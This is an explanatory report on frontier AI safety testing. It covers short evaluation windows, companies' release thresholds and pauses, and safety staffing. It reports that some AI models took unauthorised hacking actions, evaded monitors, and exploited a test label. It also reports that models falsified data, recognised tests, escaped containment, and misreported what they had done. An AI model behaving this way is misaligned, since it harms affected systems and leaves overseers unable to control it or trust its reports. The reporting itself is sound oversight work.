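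Sometimes an evaluator gets no time to test a model at all. According to Ticong, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 had caused concern in the British government. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations afterwards. But UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations, and Ticong could not establish why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

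### "Just days" at OpenAI

The best-known account of shrinking test times is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April. Its sources were eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models, and that testing had become less thorough. GPT-4's testers had six months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one current tester called the change "reckless" because more powerful models needed more caution.

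Some of the complaints were about what OpenAI tested as well as how long it spent testing. The company had said it would train special versions of its models further on material such as biology data, to see how much help a determined person could get from them. This is slow work that needs custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o and none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing snapshots rather than the version it released.

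OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models, and that there was no agreed standard for how much extra training a tester should try. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

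The sources were anonymous, but there were eight of them, and later records of very short testing windows make their account easier to believe. Comparing six months with a few days is not entirely fair, however. OpenAI began recruiting GPT-4's outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release, so the six months probably cover the whole programme, while "days" refers to what some people got with a later model. METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, though it described this as "only three weeks" in its report. OpenAI's reply is only a partial answer, because automation speeds up tests that a computer can run and grade but doesn't explain why the company hadn't done the extra training on its newer models.

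### What extra time buys

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious problems. They can try simple prompts and attacks, and run public benchmarks and other tests they already have. They usually can't design new tests, build software to help the model with a task, or repeat a test that went wrong. With more time they can do all of this, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They can also check surprising results before reporting them, which reduces false alarms.

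Charnock and colleagues base this on a review of existing research and practice and on discussions with experts. They did not compare similar teams that tested the same model for different lengths of time. Individual cases do, however, show how evaluators spend their time.

One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. All the testing windows in the table for METR, Apollo and the government institutes were shorter than that. But GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of system, and people testing its successors already knew many of the things to look for. Finding what took two months with GPT-4 might take two weeks with a similar model today.

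Testers spend some of their time finding faults in the tests themselves. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some snapshots of Astra had inferred it from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". Testers with only enough time to collect the scores would miss a fault like this. OpenAI is now retiring the test, partly because of it.

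New tests can also produce results that contradict earlier ones. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks, with an easier but forbidden target available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. UK AISI then wrote a different test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

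The setting was a simulation, and Astra often considered that it might be. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real. UK AISI was still running experiments to test this when OpenAI published the system card, so OpenAI released the model before anyone knew the answer.

Finding rare behaviour takes many runs, but testers can sometimes complete them in a few days. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo completed these runs, and another 20,000 for comparison, in a three-day testing period because OpenAI let it send a large number of requests at once. For this kind of test, permission to send more requests at once can be as useful as more testing time.

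### Where the 20-day figure comes from

The most widely cited standard for testing time is 20 business days. It appears in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of the code, as miclchen quotes it, states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, similarly says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when evaluators assess a substantially new system.

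"Most" and "often" leave room for exceptions, and the figure seems to be a professional judgement rather than a measured result. A developer could argue that a small update needs less time. Charnock and colleagues are stricter. They propose three levels of access for evaluators, and even the lowest, which they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, includes 20 business days. They also acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation.

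GPT-5 came closest to the standard among the recent models in the table. METR got its first snapshot on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but did its work in three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. METR's window for Mythos 5.1 was half the standard, and Apollo's for Astra was less than a sixth. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given external evaluators more than 20 business days, although OpenAI's early red-teaming programmes ran longer.

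Meeting the standard could be expensive. By the rough estimate earlier, a week's delay costs Anthropic between $9 million and $44 million, so giving METR another 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 would have cost between $18 million and $88 million if the release had to wait. The extra time costs much less if outside testers can start while the developer is still finishing the model.

### Can a short test be good enough?

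A short testing window can be enough, partly because many testers or computers can work at once. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. That would take about 23 years on one chip but 20 hours on 10,000. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of testers for every window length, so their longer windows also include more hours of expert work. A developer could get some of those hours by paying for a bigger team instead of waiting.

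Testing can also start before the model is finished. METR writes in its GPT-5 report that developers would ideally assess some dangers before or during training. Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its models at several stages of development. If evaluators have already spent a month with earlier versions, a few days with the final version may be enough to check what has changed.

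Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a lot over 20 business days, so an evaluator who starts early may test a version the public never uses. An evaluator who waits for the final version, however, may have only a few days to test it. It makes sense to give evaluators both versions, so that they can build and debug their tests on the early one and rerun them on the final one.

Rerunning an evaluation matters most when a developer has just fixed something. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works for many different forbidden requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, UK AISI wasn't able to test the final configuration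 properly. It therefore couldn't confirm that the fix worked.

Reusing earlier work saves time too. METR ran only a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR called its assessment preliminary, but ten days with good information may well have been more useful than a month with none. Charnock and colleagues agree that better information or deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time, though evaluators need time to use both.

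But tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests for the lower of its biology thresholds may now be too easy to be informative. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Instead, it relied heavily on its staff's experience of working with the model, which takes time to build up. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about Mythos 5.1's behaviour was somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less.

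The tasks that models can do are also getting longer. In three days, a tester could run two attempts as long as Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser, with little time to work out what went wrong in the first. Running many copies at once doesn't help much if testers have to see the result before they can fix the test. UK AISI couldn't finish testing how well monitoring software could follow Astra through long tasks.

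The most serious difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found signs of this in the written reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's test runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Testers need more realistic tests, or experiments that change what a model believes about its situation, to find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. It had earlier declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

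A short testing window therefore makes a clean result less reliable, but a serious problem found in six hours is still serious. If testers find nothing in three days, there may be nothing to find, or they may have run out of time. The evaluators are usually best placed to judge which is more likely, and on Astra, both Apollo and UK AISI said that time had limited what they could conclude. Their statements are better evidence of inadequate testing than the number of days alone. Hurried releases are a particular concern because a developer in a hurry is usually hoping for a clean result, which is the kind of result that short testing makes less reliable.

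### When system cards come late or never

Outsiders can take these reservations into account only if the developer publishes them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) explains that model reports supply evidence for a developer's safety claims and let others examine its methods. If the report comes out weeks after the model, many people will have started using the model before outsiders can examine the developer's evidence and methods.

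OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, after a final round of safety tests that some staff thought was too short. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days later.

Developers released several more models in 2025 without publishing a model card or system card at the time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Google's and OpenAI's explanations make some sense, since a minor model doesn't need a 200-page report. But the developer chooses the label, and an experimental model can harm people as easily as a finished one. Each developer could have quickly written a short card explaining which tests it had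 skipped and why.

Practice has improved since then, at least at the two companies with the most detailed recent records. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each model release, as OpenAI did with Astra. Both cards include outside evaluators' findings and some of their reservations, but they are still inconsistent about how much time evaluators had. OpenAI disclosed in Astra's card that Apollo had three days, with fast access for two of them, but not how many days UK AISI had.

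## Do companies' own release thresholds hold when rivals move first?

A developer's safety framework is supposed to determine what happens when testers find something worrying. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, and several explain in advance how a rival's behaviour could change the rules.

A framework would be tested hardest if a rival released a riskier model and the company had to hold its own back for months while losing customers. None of the 2026 cases was that severe. Companies have bypassed or loosened their rules without a rival's release forcing them to, and they have waited when the delay was short or affected only part of their work.

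### What the frameworks allow

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line.

Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must then judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

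These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly, but still allow it to lower them a long way. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, and so could any other developer with the same clause. The careless rival's safeguards would set the lower limit for all of them.

The condition about overall risk is stricter than it looks. If OpenAI's model is clearly more capable than the rival's, it lets people do things they couldn't do before, so weaker safeguards would add to the risk. That makes the clause more useful to a company that is catching up than to one in the lead.

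A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The clause's special conditions don't apply to that step, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

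Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dealt with the problem differently in their 2025 frameworks. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. For example, if one company secures its model against theft but another leaves an equally dangerous model unprotected, thieves will take the unprotected one.

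Under its framework from the same month, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model would no longer meet that threshold once a rival had released one with the same dangerous ability, so Meta did not need a separate competitor clause.

xAI's framework of August 2025 included fixed pass marks. For example, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests. A fixed mark doesn't move when a rival releases something riskier, and outsiders can easily understand it. But it is only as demanding as the test behind it, and xAI can change both.

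### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic retained the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

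Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists: the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do, and its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from what it recommends developers do. If a model could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to a weapon,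 and share recommendations with policymakers.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing it. It wrote that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards its old policy would eventually have required. The post cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

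The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases, but its uncertainty about the risk made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

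The policy document also argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. So it loosened its rule in anticipation of pressure from rivals, before any particular rival had tested the rule.

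The policy still contains some commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors do. The first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
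| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's own table, but it follows from the others, and it is the situation in which a promise would be hardest to keep. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

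It may also be a long time before the commitments to delay apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but progress is slowing for other reasons.

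Anthropic added checks on the argument that a rival's models are just as bad. If the company thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies on this argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its public mission, must approve the risk report. OpenAI has no rule requiring its board to approve an adjustment under its competitor clause.

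Critics read the February change as the end of Anthropic's most important promise, which was to stop if it couldn't make a model safe, even if others carried on. Defenders reply that the promise was never that firm. Anthropic could always amend the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Both are partly right. The old policy let Anthropic set its commitment aside, but the company would have had to explain why publicly, when everyone could see which dangerous model was involved. Under the new policy, it can go ahead without breaking any promise. It still has to publish its reasons, and fear of embarrassment may make a company more cautious than its rules require, but going ahead would now be less embarrassing.

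### Rules that gave way

The clearest case of a company bypassing a safety check predates all of these frameworks. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body set up to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

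OpenAI's outside experts were still testing GPT-4 at that time, and OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. No other company had a comparable model on the market, so Microsoft wasn't responding to a rival's release, although it hoped to take search users from Google. The board's rule failed because Microsoft could run the test without waiting for the board.

Anthropic has missed or changed smaller requirements. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and the change may well have improved the tests.

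Anthropic also changed ASL-3, its set of safeguards for models that might help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee planning to steal a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that very few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change only days before it began applying ASL-3 to a model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was motivated by the argument or by the deadline.

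OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical under the existing definition. The 2025 statement was an expectation rather than a promise, and the old rules applied in the meantime, but OpenAI had to decide what a Critical model required while it was building one.

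### Companies that waited

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. When Anthropic started to offer Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting most of a year, Anthropic may have missed the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing what happens when a rival moves first. Anthropic stopped waiting after ChatGPT launched, when holding Claude back would have prevented much less.

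#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day the looser policy took effect, though that may be a coincidence. In April, Anthropic released the model only to partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a restriction the policy didn't require. By September the public could use Fable 5.1, the more heavily safeguarded version of the newer Mythos 5.1.

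The commercial cost is unknown. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos for some months, though it could still sell its other models. OpenAI didn't wait for Anthropic and released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's later approach was closer to Anthropic's. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's staged release with that of Mythos.

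#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe several pauses in the summer of 2026, which news reports often treated as one pause with one cause.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research systems with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in, July | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly"; other work resumed case by case |
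| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | The break-in and the signs that Astra might be Critical | 28 August |
| In-house work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating, 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |

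The two-week pause followed the break-in, which didn't involve Astra. The possible Critical rating led OpenAI to restrict in-house work with Astra and delay parts of its development and release. OpenAI never announced an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how many days the possible rating delayed the release.

OpenAI wrote that the new security rules came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but it gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed just to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

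According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded publicly on 14 August that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for another two weeks.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example of a release threshold changing what a company did. OpenAI began to apply the extra safeguards for Critical models when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It argued for the release by pointing to its own safeguards and did not appeal to what rivals had done.

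But OpenAI also decided for itself when those safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra two days after confirming the rating. On release day, it disclosed in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI considered this acceptable partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when nobody told it to. A stricter company could have applied the same framework and waited longer.

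#### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on 25 September. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. But in its incident report, OpenAI linked the pause to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

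Three days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Tests found that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while The Irish Times and IANS describe the release as scrapped or cancelled.

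The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than holding back the first Astra would have, because customers could go on using a model that was less than a month old. It's also unclear what standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether an earlier model would have failed too.

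#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. In early December, it was too soon to know whether rivals would also delay.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its modelling that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

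Two or three days is about 5–7% of six weeks. The gap probably exists mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Researchers can spend December improving their methods, then start the run in January with better ones. The same group estimates that Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research would cause a longer delay. If Anthropic continued this practice throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the group estimates it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

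The estimate measures how far the delay slows AI progress, but Anthropic also wanted time to improve its security. Six weeks of security work before training could prevent a theft or an escape even if the finished model arrived only three days late.

The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain, because it depends on how late the release would be. At the $9 million to $44 million a week estimated earlier, a six-week delay would cost between $54 million and $264 million, and a three-day delay between $4 million and $19 million. If the AI Futures Project is right that the delay will hardly slow progress, Anthropic may also lose few sales.

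### Why some waited and others didn't

A clear test result makes waiting easier, but companies have waited without one. OpenAI began restricting Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating, and Anthropic's November delay followed no incident. Most of the other 2026 cases involved dangers that staff could see directly, such as a working attack on a browser or an agent inside another company's systems. In biology, by contrast, a dangerous model may just produce a high score on a written test, and people can argue for months about what the score means. A threshold is probably easier to ignore when nobody can show that a model has crossed it.

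Being ahead of rivals doesn't explain much about when companies hold back. Anthropic ties its firmest commitment to having a lead, and it may well have had one when it restricted Mythos Preview. But OpenAI delayed Astra when, according to Semafor, it was trying to regain the initiative, and it kept training on hold after its main rival had publicly declined to pause. When it released Astra after a delay of a few weeks, OpenAI still said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

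The cases differ more clearly in how much public scrutiny the companies faced. Microsoft ran its Indian test without telling the public what was in it. In 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face was front-page news, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to appear more attuned to safety while trying not to fall so far behind that customers leave.

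In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners at first. The administration had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and customers had to get government clearance before using the model, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Because the government requested the limit, the release is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's own thresholds hold.

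The most important difference between past delays and one that would test a company is probably cost. The 2026 delays with known lengths lasted weeks, and the companies kept selling older models and doing other research in the meantime. Waiting can also save a company money. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and some senior safety staff had already gone. But he thought that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure.

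This comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. Nearly all of the cases come from two companies, and most of the cases in which a company waited come from a single year, when agents had recently broken into other people's computers. The companies may be less willing to wait after a year without such incidents.

### Waits that nobody hears about

On 19 August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had been the first to pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own training pause, as Nolan reported. It had stopped training some models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, including Mythos 5's unauthorised behaviour in UK AISI's hacking tests. Depending on the dates, Anthropic may have been in the middle of its pause, or have just finished it, when it declared that a pause wasn't required. It may even have paused before OpenAI, which outsiders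 comparing the two companies in mid-August had no way of knowing.

The public learns that a company has held something back only if the company announces it or someone leaks it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, "at many points" for the sake of its mission. If so, the cases above leave out some instances of companies waiting. They probably leave out even more instances of companies breaking rules, which companies have no reason to publicise. Newspapers learned of the Indian test from a former employee, more than a year after it happened.

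A company may also describe a delay as caution when its model was going to be late anyway for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a disappointing score. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6.1 are more convincing than most because news reports gave a planned release month and a specific failure.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A developer could start by telling an outside evaluator, before testing begins, its planned release date and which test results would change it. The evaluator could later confirm whether and why the company had waited, without revealing the date to competitors in advance.

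## Who does the safety work, and can they stop a release?

A developer usually holds a model back because someone inside the company found a problem and persuaded the people in charge to act on it. Whether this happens depends on how many people are looking for problems and whether anyone has to listen to them.

### Counting the safety staff

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the broadest recent count, which she calls a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

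Other counts cover single companies. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports a figure that Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, gave when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates how many people do technical safety research full-time, partly from what each organisation publishes. Earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described Microsoft's test in India, told Fortune (2024) how many staff were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

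| Developer | Date | Safety staff | Who counts as safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers together | March 2026 | About 373 | Anyone full-time on safety; method not published |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200 | Staff working on guardrails, evaluations, severe risks, alignment, rules for model behaviour, and investigations |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety researchers |
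| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16, down from about 30 | Staff focused on AGI safety |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety researchers |
| xAI | By March 2026 | 2 or 3 | Not stated |

Counts of OpenAI's safety staff went from 15 to 200 in a year, but only the larger count includes people who build filters or run routine evaluations, so the staff almost certainly did not grow that much. The broader definition is more useful for judging how well a company can test its next model, and the narrower one for judging whether anyone is working out how to control much more capable models later.

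Job titles also don't settle who does safety work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment team tests whether models are honest and harmless, but it also designs Claude's persona, which is partly product work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes many safety goals as needing people from many departments, so a count of safety researchers may leave out an engineer who protects a model from theft.

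The 3.4% is also a share of all staff, including salespeople and lawyers. No public count gives the share of research staff, which can be very different. If a company has 4,000 employees, 1,000 of them researchers, and 150 of the researchers work on safety, then safety has 3.75% of the staff but 15% of the researchers. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would lower the first figure to 3% and leave the second unchanged. Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026, so the safety share of its staff could fall even if its safety teams grew.

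Headcounts also leave out computing power. Safety researchers need chips to train experimental models and run large tests, and a team without chips can't do much, however many people it has.

### Teams closed, merged and moved

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

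Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge was for 20% of what the company had secured by one date in 2023, not 20% each year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. This is a rough estimate, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed.

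OpenAI later closed two more teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that its members would move to other teams. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its six or seven members to other jobs in the company. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

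The testimony leaves open whether these were cuts or only changes to the organisation chart. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness did. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness until 2024, testified that OpenAI had gone from research-focused to "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. Neither witness was neutral. Kolter oversees safety for OpenAI's board. Campbell was called by Musk's lawyers, as Piedmont Exedra reports, and Musk was running a rival developer when he brought the case. Both accounts could be true, since a company can keep some of the research while giving it less weight.

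When one company closes a safety team, another can also gain staff. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which had gained the most from such moves, according to Fortune (2024). He remained in the field, but could no longer object to OpenAI's releases from inside the company.

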